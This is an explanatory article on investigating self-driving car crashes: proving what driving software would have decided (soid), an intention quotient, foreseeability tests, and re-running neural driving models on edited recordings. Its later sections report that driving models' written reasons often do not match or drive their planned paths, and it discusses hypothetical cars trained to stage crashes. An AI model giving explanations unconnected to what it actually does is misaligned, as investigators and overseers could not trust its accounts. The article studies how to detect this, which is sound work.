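Finally, soid needs the program in a form that a symbolic execution engine can read. According to the 2024 tool paper, soid already works with C programs, and with C++ programs that don't use floating-point numbers, the usual format for decimals. Engines exist for other languages, including Java, and for compiled programs, but someone would have to connect them to soid. Judson and colleagues leave to future work support for deep neural networks, which a later section discusses.

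### Proof compared with testing

An alternative is to run the program on a sample of altered scenes. This works just as well for some questions. For example, a single test in which the car waits proves that it might have waited and would not always have moved. Testing a sample is not enough when the investigator needs to know that something happens in every scene or in none.

Suppose the toy program has a bug that makes the car move, even without a signal, whenever the gap falls within a one-millimetre band between 10 and 12 metres. An investigator who tests 1,000 gaps chosen at random from that range has about a 61 percent chance of missing the band. If the car waits in all her tests, she can be 95 percent confident that it would move in less than about 0.3 percent of the range. A lawyer could reasonably ask whether the crash happened in that 0.3 percent. Symbolic execution would find the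 bug however narrow the band was, because the program has to test for the band and the engine would treat that case as a separate path.

Proof requires much more computation than testing, which limits the size of the programs an investigator can analyse. Judson and colleagues count VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, among the closest existing approaches to soid, and say that it gives up some formal guarantees to handle larger systems. An investigator can also combine the two methods by running a few thousand quick tests first. If one of them finds an exception, that settles the question and she doesn't need the solver.

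## Inferring a purpose from the pattern of answers

An investigator can use soid to prove what driving software would have decided across a family of scenes, but she has to infer the car's purpose from several of those answers. Judson and colleagues tried this on three simulated cars whose purposes they knew because they had trained the cars themselves.

### Three cars in a miniature town

The cars drove in Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of a miniature town for small self-driving robots. They ran the same program, written in C, and each learned its own decision model through Q-learning.

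Q-learning gives each action a score in each situation, written Q(s, a). The score estimates how much reward the car will collect if it takes action a in situation s and then keeps choosing the best-scoring actions. After every step of training, the method adjusts the score:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (best score in the next situation) − old Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the car has just received, γ sets how much weight later rewards get, and α sets how far one experience moves the score. With an old score of 4, a reward of 10, a best next score of 5, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the new score is 5.05. After training, the car takes the action with the highest score, so it enters the intersection if moving scores higher than stopping.

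Judson and colleagues gave each car a different set of rewards:

- The **standard** car, which corresponds to the reasonable reading of the crash, received a heavy penalty for crashing and a reward for speed. It received no penalty for moving without the right of way, as long as moving was safe.
- The **impatient** car received a reward only for speed.
- The **pathological** car received a large reward for crashing and a small one for speed, so that it would drive around instead of sitting still.

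All three also tried to avoid tailgating, which reduced stray collisions on the way into the intersection. Nobody wrote a rule telling the impatient car to ignore turn signals, so the experiment could have failed if the different rewards had produced cars that gave the same answers.

They didn't. Each car moved in the logged scene, and two "might" queries were enough to separate them:

| Query | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Paths | Time |
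| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did the car move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | About 4 s |
| Might it not have moved, with the signal changed? | Yes | No | No | 3 | About 8 s |
| Might it not have moved, with the other car's position changed too? | Yes | No | Yes | 19 | 139 to 280 s |

In the last query, the position could be anything from 1.0 to 1.5, and the signal could take any of its three settings.

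The impatient car's answers are the easiest to interpret. It would have moved at every position in the range, whatever the signal, so nothing the investigator varied made a difference. The pathological car would have moved whatever the signal as long as the other car was in its logged position, but it might have waited if the other car had been somewhere else.

### The questions behind the queries

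Judson and colleagues set out to answer two slightly different questions, which they first describe in plain English. Could a different turn signal have led the car to stay where it was? If the car had arrived first and the other car had not signalled a turn, would the first car have waited, perhaps to bait the other into passing in front of it? They expect the answers to be yes and no for the standard car, no and no for the impatient car, and no and yes for the pathological car.

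The first question matches the signal query well. The second differs from the position query in three ways. The question is about which car arrived first, while the query changes only the other car's position at the critical moment. In the question, the other car isn't signalling a turn, while the query allows every signal. Finally, the question is about what the car would have done, while the query is about what it might have done.

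The differences show up in the standard car's answers, which were yes to both the signal query and the position query. Judson and colleagues expected a yes and then a no from a reasonable car, but no car could have given those answers. The logged position, 1.376, lies between 1.0 and 1.5, so the family of scenes for the position query includes every scene in the family for the signal query. Once soid had found a signal that made the standard car wait, it was bound to find a scene in the larger family too.

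The pathological car's second yes shows that the car must have waited at some position other than the logged one, since the first query had ruled out waiting there. But the published results don't include the scene that soid found, so they don't show what the signal was or whether the car would have arrived first. A car that holds back at one position out of millions would produce the same yes as a car that regularly sets traps.

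An investigator asking about baiting could specify no signal, include only positions where the other car has not yet arrived, and correct any stored record of the arrival order. She could then ask whether the car would have waited in all those scenes.

### What the answers cost

Judson and colleagues ran the queries on a workstation and averaged each query's time over ten runs. Replacing a single position with a range made the "might" queries take 18 to 36 times as long. Most of the extra time was spent on symbolic execution, which took 126 to 254 seconds, while the solver took 5 to 54 seconds.

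A few minutes is negligible in a crash investigation that may last a year, but the time could grow quickly. If adding a second range multiplied it by another 25, a three-minute query would take over an hour, and with a third range it would take more than a day. The growth may not follow this pattern, but an investigator will often want to vary several positions and speeds together.

The experiment's results on irrelevant details were more encouraging. Judson and colleagues added a third car, outside the intersection, to the program's inputs. The queries took about twice as long, but the number of paths stayed at three and the answers didn't change. This is useful because real logs contain many cars that have nothing to do with the crash.

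They also report that "would" and "might" queries took nearly the same time, which is true when only the signal varies but not when the position is a range. With a range, soid took 166 seconds to work out whether the pathological car would always have moved and 280 seconds to work out whether it might not have. For the impatient car, the "would" query took longer, at 220 seconds against 139.

### An innocent car with the pathological pattern

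The experiment shows that these queries can separate these three cars. It doesn't show how often a car with the pathological pattern was built to cause crashes, because Judson and colleagues knew beforehand that each car was one of three kinds. The investigator of a real crash has no such list. Since no car can produce a yes followed by a no, the two queries sort all possible cars into just three groups, each containing a huge variety of programs.

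One of those programs could be the work of a careful company with a bug. Imagine an intersection where the first car to arrive goes first. The self-driving car is at its stop line, and its software counts the other car as having arrived once that car's position reaches 1.2. The programmer meant the car to wait if the other car had got there first, but swapped the two outcomes:

```
if other_position >= 1.2:   move = 1
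else:                       move = 0
```

The program also makes no use of turn signals, perhaps because the company considered them unreliable. It responds to the scenes in the experiment as follows:

| Scene | Other car's position | Signal | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real scene | 1.376 | Right | Moves |
| Signal changed | 1.376 | Left or none | Moves |
| Position changed | 1.1 | Any | Waits |

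The answers for the faulty car therefore match those for the pathological car: it moved, it would have moved whatever the signal, and it might have waited if the other car had been elsewhere. Its answers to the plain-English questions are also those expected of the pathological car, because it waits when it arrives first.

The bug even makes the faulty car appear to set a trap. The car waits while the other car approaches, and pulls out as soon as the other car crosses its line. Someone watching a video of this would find it hard to believe that nobody had planned it.

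Bayes' rule shows how little the answers help here. It says how evidence should change the odds between two explanations:

odds after = odds before × P(answers | pathological) / P(answers | faulty)

Both cars are certain to give these answers, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. If one car in a million were built to stage crashes and one in ten thousand had a bug like this, the bug would be a hundred times more likely, both before and after the queries. Those rates are invented, but sabotage by a carmaker is presumably much rarer than a programming error.

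A bug this crude would probably never reach the road, since the car would misbehave at every intersection in its first hour of testing. A more realistic fault would appear only in unusual conditions, such as when two cars arrive within a tenth of a second of each other. It could still give the pathological answers in the scenes around one crash, which are the scenes the investigator is asking about.

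An investigator can better distinguish the two explanations by asking about scenes in which they predict different decisions. Suppose she asks whether the car would have waited if the other car had broken down just short of its line. According to Judson and colleagues, a pathological car with no opportunity for a crash would move on. The faulty car would wait, because the other car had not reached 1.2.

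The investigator could also question the software about situations away from intersections, such as merging or leaving a car park. A bug in the arrival rule would affect only the decisions that use the rule, while a car built to cause crashes would presumably make dangerous moves in these other situations too. If the suspicious decisions all depend on one comparison in the code, a bug is the better explanation.

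The other two patterns also have both innocent and guilty explanations. A car whose software wrongly deletes the other car from its list of objects would move whatever the other car's signal or position, just like the impatient car. A more patient pathological car might wait briefly when the other car isn't signalling, to time the collision better. Both queries would then return yes, and the car would look reasonable.

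Training can also produce odd answers. Q-learning adjusts the score for a situation only when the car meets it, so a situation the car never met in training keeps its starting score unless the software generalizes from similar ones. If the investigator's family of scenes includes such situations, a single "might" answer may reflect a gap in the training rather than a purpose. A "would" answer that covers many ordinary scenes is much stronger evidence of a purpose.

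A harder test of the method would add faulty cars to the three that Judson and colleagues trained, and give them all to investigators who didn't know which was which. The number of faulty cars the investigators called pathological would be a good measure of how far a court should trust that label.

### Agency and the intention quotient

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how dangerous a decision was. Cano Córdoba and colleagues try to measure the danger by comparing the car's driving with the most dangerous and the safest driving possible in the same situation.

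The method starts with a model called a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. In the pedestrian example, a state includes the positions of the car and the pedestrian, the car's speed and the condition of the road. The car can brake, accelerate or coast. The pedestrian moves at random, but with a preference for using the crosswalk and not being hit. The model has about 120,000 states.

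A way of driving, or policy, assigns an action to every state. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates three probabilities for each state s:

- P_car, the chance of a collision if the car continues with its own policy
- P_max, the chance under the most dangerous policy
- P_min, the chance under the safest policy

The **scope of agency** is the difference between the two extremes:

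σ(s) = P_max − P_min

It measures how much the car's driving could still affect the outcome. The **intention quotient** measures where the car's own driving falls between the extremes, from 0 for the safest to 1 for the most dangerous:

ρ(s) = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose that two seconds before a crash the chance of a collision is 90 percent under the most dangerous driving, 10 percent under the safest and 70 percent under the car's own. The agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. Half a second before the crash, the chance is 100 percent under the most dangerous driving and 96 percent under the safest. The car is now braking as hard as it can, and its chance of a collision is also 96 percent. The agency has fallen to 0.04 and the quotient is 0.

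A simple average of the two quotients would be about 0.38, which gives the car a lot of credit for braking when it was too late to matter. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each quotient by the agency at that moment:

ρ(whole drive) = (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.04 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.04) ≈ 0.71

The agency for the drive is a plain average, 0.42 in this case.

The result depends heavily on which policies the car is compared with. The safest car is one that never moves, and almost any driving looks aggressive by comparison. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. They could presumably have chosen 10 metres or 20, which would have changed the quotients.

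### The pedestrian on the icy road

In the example, a car approaches a crosswalk on a cold day. A parked truck hides a pedestrian, the road is slippery, and the car hits the pedestrian as they cross. The crash is invented and happens only in the model.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues require agency of at least 0.5 before drawing any conclusion. If agency is high enough, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intention and a quotient of 0.25 or less counts as evidence against it. For the crash itself, the quotient was 0.73 and the agency only 0.18. The car had driven in nearly the most dangerous way available, but careful driving would not have helped much on ice with a hidden pedestrian.

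They then generate altered scenes, five at a time, varying how slippery the road is, where the slippery stretch begins and ends, how cautious the pedestrian is, and whether the truck is there. A careful car could easily avoid the pedestrian on a dry road with a clear view, so dangerous driving there is much stronger evidence about the car's purpose.

| Scenes, including the real one | Intention quotient | Agency | Time |
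| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | Not given |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

After 21 scenes, both numbers had reached their cut-offs, and the method reported evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian.

The agency value only just passed its cut-off. With an agency cut-off of 0.6, the method would have had to continue, and with a quotient cut-off of 0.9, it would not have found intention in any of these scenes. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give no reason for the cut-offs they chose, and a court would need one.

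The rise in agency is also slightly puzzling. The averages imply that the first five altered scenes had a mean agency of about 0.36, and each later batch about 0.57. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say they drew the scenes evenly from fixed ranges, in which case the batches should look alike. Their method can also favour scenes with more agency, and perhaps it did here. An expert in a real case would have to explain how she selected the scenes, because the selection affects when the method reaches a verdict.

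Two more cars went through the same analysis. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenes, which counts as evidence that it didn't intend the collision. The other stayed at about 0.53 until the method reached its limit of 100 scenes. More evidence doesn't help with a car like that, because the method has already measured its driving well enough to show that it's moderately dangerous. Whether that amounts to intention depends entirely on the cut-offs.

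### What the quotient can't detect

Each of these numbers depends on the environment model. If the simulated pedestrian jumps out of the way more readily than a real one would, the calculated chances of a collision will be wrong for every policy, and the quotient may be wrong too. Cano Córdoba and colleagues accept that a model containing everything relevant to a crash is often unavailable, though they hope realistic simulators will help. soid needs no such model, but it can't estimate how likely a collision was.

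The quotient also ignores what the software had registered. Suppose a fault prevents a car's software from registering pedestrians, and the car drives down the street at full speed with a pedestrian in its way. On a dry road with good visibility, the agency is high and the car's driving is close to the most dangerous possible, so the quotient is close to 1. By the method's definitions, this is evidence of intention to hit the pedestrian, although nothing in the software represents a pedestrian.

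Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence of intention. One of their reasons is that someone who intends an outcome must believe that their actions are a good way to bring it about, and a model of the road contains no record of the car's beliefs.

soid could help with the blind car. An investigator could ask whether its decision would have changed if the pedestrian had been further away, moving differently or absent. If the answer is always no, the pedestrian played no part in the decision, and a car can hardly be aiming at something that makes no difference to what it does. The combination works less well for the car with the swapped arrival rule. Its decisions do depend on the other car, and they are dangerous, so it would look guilty by both methods.

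### Whether "intention" is the right word

People disagree about whether software like this can intend anything, and Judson and colleagues call it deeply contentious whether such systems could ever have agency or bear moral responsibility. They avoid the question by taking a functionalist approach, asking only about functional intention. In their view, how the software reaches its decisions matters only because it affects how easily an investigator can question it.

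The swapped arrival rule raises a difficulty for this view. If the faulty program and the pathological one made the same decision in every scene anyone could construct, a functionalist would have to conclude that they had the same functional intention. Yet one came from a typing mistake and the other from a plan to defraud insurers, and most people would say that only the second car was built to do harm.

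A functionalist has two reasonable replies. One is that the two programs would almost never match in every situation, so investigators should ask more questions. The other is to accept the conclusion and keep the car's functional intention separate from the intentions of the people who built it. The two programs are, after all, equally dangerous to someone in the other car. Whether the company made a mistake or committed fraud depends on what its people intended, and an investigator would look for evidence of that in emails, test reports and the history of the code.

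The second reply means the finding about the car is weaker than it sounds. Judson and colleagues suggest that a responsible company could be found to have released a car that acted in a way consistent with a purposeful attempt to cause harm. A juror could easily mistake that for a finding that the company tried to cause harm. Judson and colleagues leave open how the law should combine findings about the car with findings about its makers. The law might punish a company more severely when both the car and its makers appear to have meant harm, or it might treat the car's behaviour only as evidence of how well the makers carried out their plan.

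Another approach is to define "intention" more strictly. In the tradition associated with the philosopher Michael Bratman, intending something involves a commitment to it. As Judson and colleagues put it, someone who intends an outcome reconsiders only when the outcome becomes impossible or counterproductive. If one route to the goal is blocked, that person looks for another.

Testing for persistence would separate many bugs from purposes. If baiting the other car isn't possible, a car that pursues collisions should try something else, such as slowing down until the other car catches up. The car with the swapped rule has no alternative to try. But persistence takes place over several decisions in a changing scene, and soid holds the surroundings fixed while it examines a single decision. The investigator would have to assemble a sequence of critical moments by hand or use an environment model.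 Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest that their quotient can be read as a measure of commitment, although they don't model how a car reconsiders over time.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also connect the two methods to an older argument about explaining actions. Some philosophers think an agent's own reasoning is enough to explain what it did, while others think an observer has to add outside assumptions, for example that the agent is broadly rational. They associate soid with the first view, because it works from the program, and their own method with the second, because it adds a model of what the car knew. The blind car example shows what can go wrong when the added assumption is false.

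Judson and colleagues note that talking about machines as if they were people can lead us to credit them with common sense or morality they don't have, or to overlook the harm they do. They don't consider this worry decisive. Researchers have described software in terms of beliefs and intentions for decades, and lawyers reason by analogy, so some of this language is probably unavoidable. They suggest that the law may eventually develop separate terms for machines, and argue that the reason for a decision will matter whatever we call it.

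### Judging the risk instead of the purpose

A court could also leave purpose aside and ask whether the car took a risk it should not have taken. Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, propose to do this with a formula that American courts use in negligence cases. A harm counts as reasonably foreseeable, and the car may be at fault, if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking precautions, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Kraus and colleagues object to methods based on counterfactual explanations because the user still has to decide who was responsible once the causes are known, which they call "extremely subjective".

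They illustrate the formula with a speeding car in a quiet neighbourhood, where a ball rolls into the road and a child runs after it. The car's own policy has an expected cost of 9,000, and slowing down sharply would have cost 37,000 in lost time and comfort, so the burden is 28,000. The expected loss from carrying on is about 1.16 million, far more than the burden, so the harm was foreseeable under the formula. On a busy highway, braking hard would probably cause a rear-end collision, which raises the burden to about 1.88 million. The expected loss there is only about 868,000, so the harm was not foreseeable under the formula.

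The formula itself requires many judgements. Kraus and colleagues want to compare each car with a reasonable self-driving car instead of a human driver, so experts would first have to agree on how a reasonable self-driving car behaves in a large library of scenes. Someone would also have to assign numerical values to a child's life and a passenger's comfort. Kraus and colleagues present most of this as research still to be done.

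In the intersection crash, the formula could well count against all three cars. Suppose that one in a hundred drivers who signal right goes straight on, and that a collision would cost $50,000 on average. The expected loss from entering the intersection is $500, while waiting for the other car to turn would take only a few seconds. Good intentions, functional or otherwise, do not excuse the standard car under this test, because it took the same risk as the other two.

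## Cars driven by neural networks

The three simulated cars that soid distinguished had learned to drive, but they received information about the road as named values, such as agent1_signal = RIGHT. Many newer driving systems instead use neural networks that process camera images. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called parameters, which training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. Judson and colleagues expect that soid would need separate tools for verifying neural networks before it could be used to question such a car. Until someone connects such tools to soid, an investigator can re-run the driving software on an edited recording. She can also read the reasons that some recent driving models generate before they act.

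### Inputs and decisions without names

A neural network consists of small units called neurons. A common type multiplies each input by a parameter, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A symbolic execution engine treats each neuron as an "if" statement with two branches. A network with only 300 neurons could therefore have up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to explore one at a time.

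A camera image has no single value for a turn signal that an investigator can set to OFF. A colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers. If the other car's indicator fills a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, it accounts for 1,200 of them. The investigator has to replace those numbers with the values they would have had with the lamp off, in every frame and from every camera that shows it. She also has to remove the lamp's glow from the bumper.

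She could instead let the 1,200 numbers take any value. The family of scenarios would then include every picture that fits in the patch. Some show the lamp off, but nearly all are meaningless static. As with other families that include impossible scenes, she would learn little from an answer that the car might have waited, because soid's example would probably be a patch of static that no camera will ever record.

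The decision can be just as hard to identify. An end-to-end network, which turns camera images directly into a planned path, may have no variable like "move". Its output is a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds, so the investigator has to define the decision herself. She could say the car decided to enter the intersection if any point in the next two seconds lies more than half a metre past the stop line, but she might get a different answer with a limit of five metres.

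An investigator can still check whether the software commanded the movement by comparing the logged path with the car's motion, which doesn't require understanding the network. She can also re-run the network on the logged images, if the car kept every frame. Some networks generate a path by diffusion, starting from random noise and gradually refining it. These networks can plan different paths for the same scene, so an exact re-run also needs the noise from the log.

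Cars that use neural networks for only part of the driving are easier to question. If a network turns the images into a list of objects and ordinary code plans a path from that list, the investigator can treat the list as the input and use soid on the planning code. She can then find out what the code would have done if the list had shown the signal as off, but not why the network put a flashing signal on the list.

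### Proving something about a network

Network verifiers work out the range of values each neuron could produce, so they don't have to explore every path. Suppose a toy network takes a gap g in metres as input, calculates a = max(0, g − 10) and b = max(0, g − 9), and plans to move if a − b is above zero. The investigator asks whether it would wait at every gap from 9 to 12 metres.

Over those gaps, a lies between 0 and 2 and b between 0 and 3, so a − b lies between −3 and 2. Part of that range is above zero, so it doesn't settle the question. The estimate is too loose because it ignores that a and b depend on the same gap. The verifier therefore splits the problem at 10 metres. Below that, a is 0, so a − b can't be positive. Above it, a − b = (g − 10) − (g − 9) = −1. Together, the two cases prove that the car waits at all of those gaps. Larger networks need more splits, and in the worst case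 the number of cases still doubles with each neuron.

Judson and colleagues cite Reluplex, a verifier from 2017. Its best-known test was on networks that steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds. Because these inputs have names, questions about the networks are much like soid's.

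Neural network verification now has an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered in 2025, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final tests. The competition uses a standard format for the properties to prove. Each property restricts a network's inputs and outputs, much as φ and β do in a soid query, so it should be easier to connect one of these tools to soid.

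Driving networks are much larger than the ones verifiers can usually handle. The aircraft networks had about 13,000 parameters each. Leading verifiers now work on some image networks with millions of parameters, but Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has about ten billion. Nobody appears to have verified a complete driving model of that size.

A faster verifier wouldn't solve the problem of describing the altered scene. With image networks, researchers often prove that small changes to the pixels can't alter the result. If x is the logged image and x′ an altered one, the property is:

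if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i, then decision(x′) = decision(x)

If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and ε is 2, the proof covers every image that differs from the logged one by slight camera noise. It doesn't cover the lamp being off, which might lower the brightness of some pixels from 230 to 90. An investigator could use the proof to rule out such noise as the reason the car moved, but not to determine whether the turn signal mattered.

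She could put an image generator in front of the driving network, with an input for the signal, and verify the two together. The proof would then cover only the images the generator can produce. If it renders unlit indicators badly, the proof would not establish how the network responds to realistic images of them.

### Re-running the software on an edited recording

The alternative to a proof is to change the recording and see what the software does. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, using vision-language-action models, which describe the road in words before planning a path. They removed an object, such as a stopped truck, that appeared in a model's own text as a reason for its manoeuvre.

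Software first located the object and traced its outline through the frames from every camera that showed it, and people corrected the outlines by hand. An image-editing program then replaced the object with plausible background. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate the results of three such programs. The highest-rated program averaged 4.61 out of 5, against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, largely because it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. A car's tail-light glare, for example, can remain on the road after the car has been edited out. The group discarded scenes in which such traces remained.

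The models then ran again on the edited images. Their new text consistently left out the removed object, but their paths didn't always follow the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5 first gave a stopped truck on the left as its reason to nudge right. With the truck removed, the model wrote that it would nudge left because of another vehicle, but its planned path stayed almost the same. An investigator should therefore base her answer on the path.

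This kind of test is open-loop, meaning that the software plans a path but the car never follows it. That is enough to find out what the software would have decided at the critical moment, since soid also freezes the surroundings. Finding out whether the crash would still have happened requires a closed-loop test, in which the simulated car moves and the simulator generates what its cameras would see next. Waymo's comparison of its car with a human driver, covered in the next section, also depends on modelling events that never happened.

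Closed-loop tests introduce their own errors. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) used a simple version in which other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the simulated car does. If that car edges into an intersection, a recorded driver won't brake for it as a real one might. Simulators that model the other drivers can make them too orderly. Song and colleagues avoided the popular simulator CARLA partly because its vehicles' idealised movements miss much of how people drive.

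Small errors in the log can affect the result as much as the edit does. In 300 scenes, Song and colleagues gave a driving model a false sideways speed equal to 10 percent of its forward speed and left the images unchanged. The end of its planned path moved by 5.89 metres on average, more than twice as far as the false speed would have carried the car. Even an error of 2 percent moved it by 0.55 metres. Before editing the recording, an investigator should check that the software reproduces the logged path from it.

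The investigator also needs a control edit, because a decision can change for reasons unrelated to the object she removed. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, tested models that watch accident videos and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep their speed. They masked the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object, or a piece of background. One model's decision changed in 45.7 percent of cases whether they masked the cause or an irrelevant object, and in 45.8 percent when they masked background. People doing the same task changed their decisions mainly when the cause was masked.

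An investigator who had masked only the cause would have seen the decision change almost half the time and might have concluded that the object mattered. Oh and Lee had trained general-purpose models with one to seven billion parameters for the task, and real driving software may be more selective. But masking an unrelated object as a control takes little extra work. If removing a parked car on the far side of the road changes the decision as often as removing the pedestrian, the experiment provides no evidence that the pedestrian made a difference.

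### What a set of runs can prove

Suppose the investigator edits out the turn signal, runs the software 300 times with small variations in the scene, and the car waits every time. As with the randomly chosen gaps in an earlier section, this isn't proof, but it does limit how often the car is likely to have moved. If the car moves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it wait in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

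(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good except when there are only a few runs:

| Runs in which the car always waits | Exact upper bound on p | 3/n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Manalu and colleagues ran each test with three random seeds, which are starting values for the software's random choices. Three seeds are reasonable for averages over hundreds of scenes, but for a single crash, three runs with the same result would not rule out that the car does the opposite more than half the time.

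The bound holds only if the 300 runs are independent. If the investigator edits 100 scenes and runs each with three seeds, and the seed makes no difference, she has done only 100 independent tests, and the bound rises to about 3 percent. The bound also applies only to the mix of scenes she sampled. If the car moves whenever a rare glare appears on the windscreen, and none of her scenes includes that glare, running them more times will not reveal it.

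More runs don't correct a simulator's mistakes. If simulated pedestrians are easier to detect than real ones, 3,000 clean runs will give a precise estimate of how the car responds to simulated pedestrians, but that estimate may not hold for real ones.

Sampling has one advantage over soid when software makes random choices, because it can estimate how likely a decision was. Suppose the car enters the intersection in 90 of 100 runs with the signal on, and in 40 of 100 with the signal edited out. If an investigator uses the same 100 seeds both times, then in at least 50 of the 90 runs in which the car entered, it would have waited without the signal. She can find the exact number by comparing the two runs for each seed. If the log contains the seed from the real crash, she can use it to find out what the software would have planned in the edited scene.

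### Reasons in the model's own words

A vision-language-action model might produce a sentence such as "slow down for the pedestrian" just before it plans a path. The sentence could be useful evidence of why the car moved as it did if the path depended on it, so Manalu and colleagues tested whether changing the sentence changed the path.

They let each model write its reasons, edited the text, fed it back in, and had the model plan a path from the same images. In one test, another AI model rewrote the decision, for example by changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Any change of wording might shift the path slightly, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

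effect of edit = path change after edit − path change after paraphrase

They measured path change as the average distance between matching points on the two paths. For scale, they measured how far each path moved when they blanked out the cameras.

In a separate test, they checked whether the direction in a model's unedited text matched the side on which its path ended. The results for three models on the same set of recorded drives were:

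| Model | Text and path agree on left or right | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text | Path change with cameras blank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text usually matched its path, and on a second set of drives the two agreed in 187 of 202 scenes. But rewriting the decision in the text changed the path less than deleting the text did, so the text's content seems to have had little influence. The text and the path may agree because both reflect something else, such as the driving instructions AutoVLA receives.

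Alpamayo-1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Rewriting its decision moved the path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did, so the decision's content had some influence. Yet its unedited text matched the direction of its path in only 46 percent of scenes, slightly worse than a coin toss.

That second figure may be a little unfair to the Alpamayo models. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by where the path ended, but on a road that bends left, a car that nudges right within its lane can still finish to the left of where it was first pointing. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), on checking a car's text against its path during the drive, identifies this as a general difficulty, because the text often describes movement relative to the scene while the path is a list of coordinates. A fairer test would measure the nudge from the centre of the lane.

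Song and colleagues found an even weaker connection between text and planning in models they trained themselves. When they replaced the decision in a model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, its planning score went from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. A similar model with no camera input and no written reasoning scored 92.92. When they instead removed information about the car's speed, recent movements and route, the score fell to 54.56. The models had apparently learned to continue whatever the car was already doing.

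An average score can hide large changes in a few scenes, so those results don't prove that the text never mattered. Another of their tests provides stronger evidence. They reversed the sideways part of the car's recorded movements, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and kept the images the same. In every sample they inspected, the model's text still supported the correct direction while the path went the other way.

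The way these models learned to write may explain this. Song and colleagues created the training examples by giving GPT-4.1, a general-purpose AI model, the path a human driver had taken and having it explain why that path made sense. A model that imitates such examples learns to write plausible justifications for good driving, but nothing in that process makes its own path depend on the justifications it writes.

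The model with no camera input resembles the blind car in the previous section. If an investigator edits the pedestrian out of the images and the path stays the same, the software may be relying almost entirely on the car's speed and recent movements. She should vary those inputs too before concluding that the software was unresponsive to the pedestrian.

Training can strengthen the connection between text and path, though perhaps not by much. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model made its decision. When people evaluated a leading driving model, better reasoning didn't consistently accompany better paths. Their training method improved faithfulness, as they measured it, by 4 percent over the best existing method for aligning text and action, and by 18 percent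 over training on path errors alone.

An investigator should compare the car's text with the path the car commanded, rather than with how it actually moved. *Do What You Say* (2025), a paper on robots, defines unfaithfulness as a mismatch between the written plan and the physical outcome. By that definition, a car would count as unfaithful if its text and command both called for a stop but its brakes failed.

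### Asking the model "what if"

An investigator might also ask a model directly what it would have done in a different scene. This is closer to cross-examination than anything soid does, but the answer is still text, and it may not match what the model would actually plan in that scene.

Oh and Lee trained one version of each model they studied to explain what caused an accident, and how it might have been avoided, before choosing an action. Another version chose without that step. In one model, the extra reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 21.7 to 45.7 percent in scenes where the car should have stopped, but lowered it from 59.3 to 45.1 percent in scenes where the car should have kept its speed.

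With the extra reasoning, the model had become more cautious, but this doesn't mean it understood what caused the accidents. On ordinary videos with no accident, versions with the extra reasoning chose to stop or slow down 61 to 69 percent of the time, compared with 12 to 25 percent for those without it. The reasoning also had little effect on which parts of the image the models relied on.

This bias could mislead a court. If a company asks its model whether it would have braked for a more visible pedestrian, the model may answer yes only because such questions tend to produce cautious answers. The investigator would do better to edit a more visible pedestrian into the recording and see whether the planned path changes.

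### What an investigator could assert about one crash

Suppose the car in the intersection crash had been running an end-to-end network that also wrote out its reasons. An investigator with good logs and full access might be able to make these statements:

| Method | Statement it could support | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
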